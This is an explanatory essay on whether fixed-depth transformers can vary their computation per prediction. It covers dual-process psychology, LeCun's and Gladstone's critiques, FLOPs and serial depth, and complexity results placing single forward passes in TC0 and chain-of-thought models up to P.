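# Variable computation per prediction in neural networks, and the limits of fixed-depth architectures

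## Fast and slow thinking, and how a network makes a prediction

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many multiplications and additions. The values it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples. Adaptive computation is any method that makes a network do more work on some inputs than on others. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which in its standard form instead puts every prediction through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or would take a person a page of algebra to find.

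People do not seem to work this way. They answer some questions at once and labour over others. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. Critics of the transformer borrowed these terms to argue that a network with a fixed number of layers has only a System 1. Their criticism does not depend on all of the theory behind the terms, much of which psychologists dispute.

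### Two kinds of thinking

The best-known account of fast and slow thinking is Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Its first chapter, which *Scientific American* reprinted as *Of 2 Minds*, shows the reader a photograph of an angry woman and then the problem 17 × 24. Readers see the anger at a glance. They can tell that 123 and 12,609 are wrong answers to the problem, but to find the exact one they must recall the method, carry out its steps in order and remember the partial results. Their pupils widen while they work and narrow again once they reach 408 or give up.

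Kahneman defines System 1 as thinking that runs automatically and quickly, with little or no effort, such as reading a billboard, driving on an empty road or answering 2 + 2. System 2 directs attention to mental work that demands it, such as filling out a tax form or checking a complicated argument. Practice can make a demanding task automatic, which is how a chess master finds strong moves without effort. Attention is limited, so a driver shouldn't work out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic. System 2 stays in a low-effort mode until System 1 has no answer or something surprising happens. A machine could have the capacity for harder work but lack a mechanism to trigger it.

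Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters" and said that neither is located in a particular part of the brain. He took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In 1999, Stanovich had listed the claims of a dozen or so theories in two columns, with neutral headings so as not to favour any one theory (Evans and Stanovich, 2013, *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*). One column described fast, parallel, nonconscious and automatic processing, and the other slow, serial, conscious and controlled processing.

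Both authors later dropped the word "system" because it suggests that the mind has exactly two mechanisms, when the fast side is really many different processes. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which they define by very few features. A Type 2 process needs working memory, the limited store that holds material while a person works on it, and it supports hypothetical thinking. A Type 1 process runs by itself and doesn't need working memory. Type 1 processes are typically fast, but speed doesn't define them. Evans considers it a fallacy to infer that a process is Type 1 because it is fast, which is a reason to be cautious about equating System 2 in a machine with a longer running time.

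Some evidence for the distinction between fast and slow thinking comes from experiments that limit time or working memory. In one task, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Across three experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions ("some addictive things are not cigarettes") but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones ("some vitamin tablets are not nutritional"). When later experimenters added a time limit or a second task that loaded memory, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced answers more. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these changes had merely made the task harder, one would expect participants to guess, which would have reduced the influence of belief as well.

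Critics dispute the division into two columns. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate their case in *The Insidious Number Two*: nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control vary together, there are good reasons to think that they do not, and psychologists should abandon the scheme. One of their examples, quoted in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is a puzzle: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but "ten cents" comes to mind first, and no experimenter has found a way to make a different first answer appear. The response is therefore uncontrollable, which belongs in the first column, but it is also intentional, which belongs in the second, because it comes only to people who mean to solve the problem.

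*The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018) replied that a dual-process theory can rest on a single dichotomy, and that other features need not correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with no others predicts nothing, and they quoted several of their opponents giving the usual description of Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't refute the one claim that the argument about neural networks borrows, that some thinking takes more effort than other thinking.

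De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, treats it as undisputed that deliberation takes more time and effort than intuition, partly because psychologists define it that way. Whether the two differ in kind or only in degree remains open. In an earlier article, *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, he argued that no good evidence settles the question and that psychologists need not care. In the 2023 paper, he finds no solid basis for the common assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers. He also thinks the leading theories do not explain well how a person knows when to start deliberating and when to return to intuition. Engineers who build networks with variable computation face the same problem when they design a halting rule, the test that determines when a network stops computing and gives its output.

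### How the labels reached machine learning

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, presented the System 1 and System 2 labels to a large technical audience on 11 December 2019, in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), System 1 is current deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) and System 2 is future deep learning. Slowness was a minor part of the contrast. Bengio wanted networks that could reason, plan, represent causes and combine known concepts in ways that never occurred in training; one of his examples was escaping from a car by hitting the window with a headrest. In the lecture's abstract, he proposed to achieve this partly through attention mechanisms that focus computation on a few concepts at a time. This affects where computation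 goes, but in the slides he does not call for more steps on harder problems.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described the distinction in more computational terms. His proposed machine has two ways of acting, named by analogy with Kahneman's systems. In Mode-1 the machine goes from perception to action in a single pass. In Mode-2 it plans. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts what would follow, and a cost module rates how bad the outcome would be with a single number. The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and the machine carries out the first action in it. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) likens this to model-predictive control, an established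 engineering method, except that here the machine learns its predictive model. Mode-2 takes a lot of computation and, much like Kahneman's reader, who cannot multiply while turning left, LeCun's machine can apply it to only one complex task at a time.

More recently, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) compared System 1 to a single forward pass of a network and System 2 to inference in several steps, such as a chain of thought, where a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This comparison makes a loose psychological distinction measurable for engineers.

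### One forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unhelpful" might be split into "un" and "helpful". The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer takes in these lists, one for each position in the text, and passes revised lists of the same length to the next layer. The designer sets the number of layers before training, which is why engineers call the architecture fixed-depth.

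Each layer of a transformer does two things. First, attention compares the list at each position with the lists for earlier tokens, weights those lists by how well they match, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the position's list. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information from "trophy" to the position of "it". Then a smaller network inside the layer transforms the list at each position separately.

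After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass, and in a language model it yields one prediction, the next token. To produce a sentence, the software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model predicts a marker for the end of the answer. The software stores each layer's results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so a new pass computes only what the new token requires.

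Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. At layer 10, a position can use what layer 9 produced for earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 produced for them. Only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, so the next pass starts with that token and the cache, however much other information the last layer held.

Older designs treat text differently. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, its state, which it revises at each step:

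h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the token that arrives at step t, h(t) is the state after that token, and f is the same set of operations at every step. After 500 tokens the network has made 500 updates, each building on the last, so its chain of computation grows with the length of the text, while a transformer's number of layers stays fixed. But the network spends no more computation on a hard prediction than on an easy one. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru et al., 2025) points out that most modern recurrent networks update their state only with new information, so the updates stop when the text does. In principle f could be run again without a new token, and some researchers have built networks that do this, but it is unusual.

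### Total work, width and depth

"More computation" can mean several things. Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOPs; one FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Parallel width is the number of operations that can go on at the same moment. Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another, however many processors stand ready. Small sums are enough to pull the three apart:

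| Job | Total (FLOPs) | Width | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double each of eight prices | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Add eight prices in pairs, then add the pairs, then the two halves | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Add eight prices one after another to a running total | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Grow a savings balance for eight years, at a rate that depends on each year's balance | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Eight clerks could double the eight prices in the time one clerk needs to double one. Seven of them would sit idle while the savings balance was calculated, because nobody can look up the rate for year five until year four is done. The two ways of adding reach the same answer with the same number of additions, but one has less than half the serial depth of the other. Serial depth is therefore a property of the procedure, and a task that seems to need many sequential steps may have a shallower procedure that nobody has tried.

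A transformer is very wide and, by comparison, shallow. In a model with 10 billion weights in 40 layers, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 20 billion FLOPs per token, plus the comparisons in attention. Graphics processors can do huge numbers of these operations in parallel, but they cannot start layer 12 until layer 11 has finished. The pass therefore has a serial depth of 40 layers, each of which is itself a short sequence of steps. Making every layer wider adds weights and FLOPs but does not change the number of layers that must run in sequence.

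Each prediction uses a fixed number of layers but only a roughly fixed number of FLOPs. Attention has more earlier tokens to compare as the text grows, so the thousandth prediction takes somewhat more computation than the tenth. This increase depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the word is to predict, so an easy word late in a document gets more arithmetic than a hard word near the start.

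### Per prediction and per answer

An answer usually consists of many predictions, and each one adds computation. Suppose the imaginary 40-layer model receives Kahneman's problem, 17 × 24. If it outputs "408" at once, and the number is a single token, the answer takes one forward pass, with about 20 billion FLOPs and a serial chain of 40 layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, generating 30 tokens in all, the answer takes 30 passes and about 600 billion FLOPs. The serial chain can then be up to 1,200 layers long, because each pass starts from the token that the previous pass produced.

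Computation per prediction has not changed. The model used 40 layers to predict the token "408", the same number it used for every equals sign. The last step was easier only because 340 and 68 were already in the text for the model to attend to.

Much of the disagreement over whether language models can think slowly comes from whether writers count computation per prediction or per answer. Gladstone and colleagues, who propose a transformer that refines each prediction over several steps, say in a footnote that they mean computation per prediction, and on that basis they deny that ordinary language models can allocate it dynamically. A model that writes 30 tokens for one sum and 3,000 for another uses at least a hundred times as much computation on the second answer, but this doesn't count as dynamic allocation under their definition.

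## The argument that a fixed forward pass cannot match effort to difficulty

The amount of computation a transformer uses to predict a token does not depend on how hard the token is to predict. Critics who deny that a transformer can think slowly usually begin with this fact, but they need several more premises to show that it limits what a language model can work out.

### The cost of one token

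*AgentTTS* (2025), a paper on dividing a computing budget among tasks, gives a common estimate for a standard transformer:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2M + 4LDt

Here M is the number of weights, excluding the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each list, and t is the number of earlier tokens. The 2M term is one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the 4LDt term is the computation for attention.

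A model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers uses roughly 143 billion FLOPs to predict a token that follows 1,000 others, with 140 billion for the weights and about 2.6 billion for attention. It uses the same 80 layers and the same number of FLOPs to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" as to predict any digit in the product of two ten-digit numbers, if it writes one digit per token and the preceding text is equally long. The last digit of the product is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The tenth digit from the right depends on all twenty digits of the factors, through ten single-digit products and the carries from the nine columns to its right.

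In this model, the growing amount of computation for attention exceeds that for the weights after about 53,000 tokens. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers, needs about 0.8 quintillion FLOPs for the weights and 4.1 quintillion for attention to read a million tokens. This growth does not depend on how hard a word is.

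Mixture-of-experts models don't normally match computation to difficulty either. Where a standard layer has one small network, these models have several, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The 2M in the formula then covers only the active weights. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, uses two of its eight experts per token, and so a quarter of the weights in that part of the network, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025). The choice of experts depends on the token, but every token still passes through every layer. A designer could also let the number of experts vary, but it is normally constant.

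### What follows from a constant cost

Problems differ in the number of serial steps they need, but a forward pass has a fixed number. Some problems therefore need more steps than a pass provides, and the network wastes computation on easy ones. Critics often conclude that the model cannot solve the hard problems at all, or that it cannot match effort to difficulty. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption.

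| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A pass wastes computation on easy predictions | A cheaper procedure gives the same output, and the network cannot stop early |
| A single pass cannot solve some problems | No procedure solves them in as few serial steps as the pass has |
| The model cannot solve those problems at all | It cannot spread the steps over several passes |
| The model does not match effort to difficulty | Nothing leads it to use more computation on harder problems |

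Waste is the easiest part of the argument to establish, since one example of a method that needs less computation is enough. If a much smaller network also predicts "Paris", the large one used more computation than it had to. The extra computation doesn't make the prediction wrong.

Showing that a pass cannot solve a problem is much harder, because it requires ruling out every shallower procedure, such as adding the eight prices in pairs. Complexity theorists have proved this for some problems, under certain assumptions. The claim concerns serial depth, not FLOPs, so a wider network would not help.

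The last two conclusions are about whole answers, so no fact about a single pass can establish them. They are also independent. A model might be able to run as many passes as a problem needs but distribute them at random, or it might distribute them perfectly but be limited to too few for the hardest problems.

### LeCun's constant-computation claim

In a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the reasoning of language models very primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". He says the computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens, regardless of whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend more time on harder problems.

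His premise is right, except that attention takes more computation as the context grows. But if total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, as he says, effort fails to track difficulty only if the number of tokens also fails to track it, and he offers no evidence of that. His argument was a fair description of a chatbot that answered immediately, but later that year companies began to release reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

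LeCun claims in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, that language models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output". As a statement about serial depth, this is true if the output is one token but false if it is a whole answer.

The same slides list reasoning, planning and maths among the things language models are not good at. Two years later, LeCun opened a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. The systems he had in mind are probably still fixed-depth transformers. If so, constant computation per token did not keep them from succeeding at maths.

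By 2025, Yann LeCun's objection had changed. On the Big Technology Podcast that year, he granted that a model uses more computation on a question when it generates extra tokens, and that this works to some extent, but he still thought it very limited. He describes reasoning as a search through possible solutions with some test for success, and says people carry it out in mental models rather than in words. For example, anyone can imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees and see that it looks the same as before. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, an online summary of one of his talks, explains that such a search would also match effort to difficulty, because it could continue until it solved the problem.

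In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure. The Brown slides don't mention constant computation and define System 2 as planning with a world model. This objection concerns the kind of computation rather than the amount. It is also difficult to test, because any language model that gains a successful search procedure no longer counts as pure.

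### Three facets of System 2 thinking

Gladstone and colleagues treat the fixed budget as one of several shortcomings. Their 2025 paper names three "facets" of System 2 thinking, which they call a good first step and not a complete list:

- Dynamic allocation of computation means giving harder tasks more effort. People generally take longer to decide whether to change careers than to decide what to eat for lunch.
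- Modelling uncertainty in continuous state spaces means representing how unsure a prediction is when the possible outputs, such as video frames, do not come from a finite list.
- Verification of predictions means judging how good a candidate prediction is, which can help a network decide when to stop.

They then compare four architectures, two of which refine a prediction over repeated passes. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it step by step. An energy-based transformer, their own design, assigns each candidate prediction an energy, a score that is lower for a better fit, and adjusts the candidate to reduce it.

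| Architecture | Dynamic allocation | Uncertainty | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | No | No | No |
| Recurrent network | No | No | No |
| Diffusion transformer | Yes | No | No |
| Energy-based transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries describe the usual form of each architecture. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that some networks vary computation per prediction but say few people have adopted them. The "no" for uncertainty also matters less for text than for images, because a language model already gives a probability for every possible next token.

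The "yes" for diffusion under dynamic allocation is more of a problem, because it shows only that the model can compute for longer. A user can run more steps, but the model has no measure of whether a particular image needs them. Spending the extra steps where they help would require something like verification, which the table puts in another column.

In a formal appendix, the authors also conflate dynamic allocation with Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given unlimited time and memory. They argue that a standard transformer is not Turing complete for each prediction because its depth is finite. But a network that takes between one and a hundred steps, depending on the input, allocates computation dynamically without being Turing complete, and a Turing-complete machine may waste most of its steps.

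They also define System 2 thinking as a quantity, the average gain from extra computation:

gain = average over problems x of [P(x, F) / P(x, F₀) − 1]

P(x, F) is the model's performance on problem x when the network is run F times (F function evaluations), and F₀ is the smallest number of runs that yields a valid prediction. The gain is measured relative to performance at F₀, so a rise from 40% to 50% on every problem is a gain of 25%. F is the same for all problems, so a model can score well without using more runs on hard problems than on easy ones. The formula also does not require the extra runs to go into a single token. A language model that does better by writing out its reasoning would therefore seem to qualify, although the paper denies that such a model allocates computation dynamically.

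### Chain of thought and pause tokens as counterexamples

The natural reply is that language models already vary their computation by writing more or fewer tokens. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024) respond to this in an appendix of counterarguments in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, the forerunner of the 2025 paper. Elsewhere in the paper, they grant that chain of thought gives a model additional depth and often improves its results considerably. But they object that tokens are discrete, which limits how fine-grained a "thought" can be. They also object that chain of thought happens outside the architecture and that each token still receives a finite amount of computation.

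The complaint about discreteness has some merit. The language models in the 2024 paper choose among 50,277 tokens, so one token carries at most about 16 bits of information, far less than the list of numbers from which the model computed it. This does little harm in arithmetic, since "340" fully records the intermediate result. It probably matters more for something like LeCun's rotating cube, which is hard to describe in words. Even so, the model does more computation when it generates more tokens.

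The point about architecture was fair when users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but reasoning models learn to do this in training. In 2025 the authors add that models should ideally learn it from unsupervised training, on raw data without marked answers, because they think reinforcement learning works only where rules can easily check the result, as in maths and code. That is a reasonable worry about how far the method generalises, but in raising it they assume that the method does vary computation. It's also hard to say where an architecture ends. An energy-based transformer has a fixed number of layers too, and gets its extra computation from a loop that reruns them. The main difference is that its designers train it with the loop in place.

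Pause tokens, the other counterexample, carry no content but give the model extra forward passes before it answers. In the 2024 paper, the authors reply that the model cannot tell when it has computed enough, because it cannot judge how plausible its predictions are. They thereby concede that the model can compute for longer and dispute only whether it uses the extra computation well. They say that diffusion models have the same defect, yet they credit diffusion with dynamic allocation in that paper's table as well. The 2025 appendix no longer discusses pause tokens.

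The answer is even weaker against chain of thought, because the model itself predicts the marker that ends its reasoning, and training can teach it when to do so. How well it learns this is an empirical question.

### Whether allocation per token matters

The remaining complaint, that every token gets the same computation, is true. But if a model can break a hard step into smaller ones that each fit into a forward pass, it can use more computation by writing more tokens. For example, it can work out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Because total computation can then vary from answer to answer, fixing it per token need not reduce accuracy, although it does cost money.

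Allocating computation per token matters more when the model cannot write out intermediate steps, either because it must answer immediately or because its output is not text. It also matters when a model reaches a step that is too long for one pass and, without detecting the problem, writes a wrong result that later steps rely on. Gladstone and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they remark that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

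LeCun expressed a related worry as a formula in his Harvard slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. But the formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that checks its work can recover, and writing more may then make a correct answer more likely. How much the least reliable prediction matters therefore depends on how often models catch their own errors.

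The 2025 experiments cannot settle this because their language models were, according to the paper, too small to benefit from chain of thought. A fairer test would compare a model that refines each token with one that uses the same amount of computation to write more tokens.

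## What complexity theory proves about fixed depth

Complexity theorists have tried since the 1980s to prove that circuits of limited depth cannot solve certain problems, and in the early 2020s a few of them extended the results to transformers. Their theorems are precise, but the most interesting ones depend on unproved conjectures.

### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits, each 0 or 1, into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Size corresponds to total computation, and depth corresponds to serial depth.

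A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually allow polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. They then sort problems by how much depth circuits of that size need to solve them.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. Its gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) restates the proven result that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether most of their input bits are 1, so TC0 is strictly larger. NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but its depth may grow with the logarithm of the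 input length, increasing by a constant amount each time the length doubles. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of sequential steps.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Constant depth, with majority gates | Multiplying two n-digit numbers |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with log n | Composing n permutations of five objects |
| L | Memory for a fixed number of counters | Following arrows from A to B when each point has only one outgoing arrow |
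| NL | The same memory, plus lucky guesses | Finding whether any chain of arrows leads from A to B |
| P | A polynomial number of steps | Deciding whether a set of if–then rules contradict one another |

Each class contains all the ones above it. From NC1 down, each example is complete for its class, which means roughly that a shallower method for the example would give one for every problem in the class.

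Multiplication belongs in the top row because constant-depth circuits can compute it. The schoolbook method passes carries from column to column, but these circuits avoid the long chain of carries by adding all the partial products at once. The depth theorems therefore do not rule out multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a single pass, even though multiplication is the standard example of slow thinking.

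### Why a forward pass stays inside TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the best-known limit on transformers, which they summarise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. This holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove the limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and the network has log precision, which means it stores each number in at most a fixed multiple of log n bits on an input of n tokens. This is just enough to record a position in the text or a count of tokens.

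The proof converts each layer into a circuit of constant depth. A list of c × log n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can store a table of answers for any function of such a list and look up the right one in constant depth. The small calculations inside a layer can be done this way. Attention also has to add up contributions from all n positions, which majority gates can do in constant depth. A stack of 40 layers is 40 times as deep as a single layer, so its depth is still constant.

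Log precision is a reasonable model of real networks. Many store their numbers in 16 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of an input length of 65,536. But a real network's precision does not grow with its input. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) reports that with a constant number of bits the limit tightens to AC0. Such a network could not take a majority vote over arbitrarily long inputs, and this limit does not depend on any conjecture.

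Other ways of modelling a transformer give similar results. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result that any log-precision transformer can be replaced by a logical sentence about its input, built with phrases such as "for most positions". According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey from August, essentially all known results tend to put transformers without chain of thought inside TC0.

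### The conjecture underneath

Being inside TC0 seriously limits fixed-depth transformers only if some problems lie outside TC0. Composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, so if TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can do it in one pass for inputs of every length. If the two classes are the same, this argument fails. The corresponding claim about if–then rules needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. Neither assumption has been proved.

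AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but this does not seem to be one of them. It does not appear in *OpenAI Math* (2026), an index of the theoretical computer science manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, and no separation appears among the papers posted to the field's main preprint server, ECCC (2026), between late October and 21 November. A known lower bound on the number of wires in shallow threshold circuits would separate the classes if someone proved it with a sharper constant for an NC1-complete problem. As of August, nobody had published such a proof.

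The most closely related result of the autumn is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns algebraic circuits built from addition and multiplication. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, and they are probably right, but this kind of belief is less safe than it looked a year ago. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

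### Eight permutations in three levels

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. Five digits can represent it, where the first digit gives the new position of the object in position 1, the second gives the new position of the object in position 2, and so on. For example, 21345 swaps the first two objects, and 23451 moves every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Composing two permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both in order.

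Suppose someone performs eight permutations in a row and asks where everything ended up. The obvious method composes the first two, then adds the third, and so on, which takes seven steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The alternative is to compose neighbours in pairs:

| Stage | Permutations left |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 23451, 52341, 12435, 23451, 21345, 12354 |
| After level 1 | 31245, 23415, 23541, 21354 |
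| After level 2 | 42315, 13452 |
| After level 3 | 53412 |

The first object ends in position 5, and following it through the eight original permutations gives the same answer. Both methods take seven compositions, but pairing arranges them in three levels (four, then two, then one), and the compositions within a level can run in parallel. A thousand permutations need ten levels, and a million need twenty.

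Pairing works because regrouping the permutations without reordering them does not change the result, and because any number of permutations combine into one of the same 120. Many other processes do not meet the second condition. In the savings account whose interest rate depends on the balance, the combined effect of years five to eight is a table with an entry for every possible balance at the start of year five. With that many possible states, combining steps before their input is known takes too much computation. This is roughly why theorists expect that some problems in P cannot be solved by any shallow method.

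The problem's difficulty also depends on the number of objects. With four or fewer, it is in TC0. The mathematician David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five, it is as hard as any problem in NC1. The two versions can look equally sequential to a person, but only the first is known to be in TC0.

### How far a fixed depth reaches

A finite-state machine can follow permutations. It has a fixed number of states (here the 120 arrangements), reads its input once, and updates its state at each symbol. A regular language is a set of inputs that some finite-state machine can recognise. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise any regular language. The paper also proves that such a transformer can decide graph connectivity, which means finding whether a path links two points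 in a network.

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer repeats a block of layers about log n times and uses the same weights for all input lengths. Earlier researchers had a similar construction based on pairing, but it needed different weights for each length and an unusual architecture. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, every position has to work out which other position to combine with next. This involves division and remainders, so they first show that seven layers are enough to divide small integers.

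The same construction has a consequence for ordinary transformers, because a block repeated a fixed number of times is just a special case of a fixed stack. A network with d layers can solve these problems exactly up to a length that grows exponentially with d:

| Layers | Regular languages | Graph connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Strings of up to 107 symbols | Up to 128 points |
| 80 | Strings of up to 440,000 symbols | Up to 2.1 billion points |

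These figures imply that adding four layers doubles the length of string the network can handle, and adding two doubles the size of the graph. A 32-layer network could therefore compose about a hundred permutations in one pass. Adding width is much less effective than adding depth. Under the usual conjectures, a network of fixed depth could handle strings of every length only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the string's length.

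The figures show what is possible, but not where failure begins. If TC0 differs from NC1, every fixed-depth transformer makes a mistake on some sufficiently long list of permutations, but no theorem says how long that list must be for a 32-layer network. An asymptotic result like this one concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not rule out a transformer that succeeds on every input a user will ever type.

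The impossibility results are also worst-case, meaning that a network fails if it gets even one input of a given length wrong. For most tasks, a network might still succeed on typical inputs, which may be much easier than the hardest ones. Composing permutations is an exception. Inserting a random permutation after each item on the list and its inverse before the next makes any list look random without changing the result. Adding a little randomness to a method that worked on nearly all random lists would therefore give a method that worked on every list.

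Growing depth is a modest form of adaptive computation, because the number of repetitions in this construction depends only on the length of the input. A long, easy text gets more repetitions than a short, hard one. The theorem shows that being able to compute for longer helps, but it leaves open how a network would detect that it needs to.

### What chain of thought adds

A transformer that writes tokens before it answers escapes the TC0 limit, provided that it writes enough of them. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal relate the power of such a model to the number of intermediate tokens:

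| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | All regular languages, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain has about ten tokens, or some fixed multiple of ten. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where such a short chain would help. Their 2025 paper shows that a chain must grow faster than log n to recognise every regular language, again under standard conjectures.

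A chain whose length grows linearly with the input is long enough to track permutations. After each permutation, the model writes down the current arrangement, then computes the next token from only that arrangement and the next item in the input.

To solve every problem in P, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and whether it moved left or right. Before the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. It uses attention to add up the moves so far, which gives the position, and then to find the most recent token that recorded a write there. A chain of t tokens can therefore reproduce t steps of the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's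 computation on an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a chain of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P.

Gladstone and colleagues are right that a standard transformer is not Turing complete for each prediction. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* lists the result that transformers can simulate any Turing machine when there is no limit on the length of their chain of thought, so the fixed depth of each pass does not limit what they can compute over a whole answer.

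In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They proved that, if TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer of bounded depth cannot give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. But a transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem by writing out a derivation. They also studied dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

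*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, considers networks that store each number in a constant number of bits. Without a chain of thought, these networks can solve only problems in AC0. A chain of T tokens lets them solve any problem that has a Boolean circuit of size T, essentially by writing down the output of one gate at a time. The circuit can have any depth, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

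These positive results show only that suitable weights exist, whereas the TC0 limit covers every set of weights, including any that training produces. The researchers chose the weights by hand, for an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, assume that attention is divided equally among the best-matching tokens, with none going to the rest, and they slightly alter how each layer rescales its input. The proofs do not show that training would find such weights, or that a model would write a long chain when a problem needs one.

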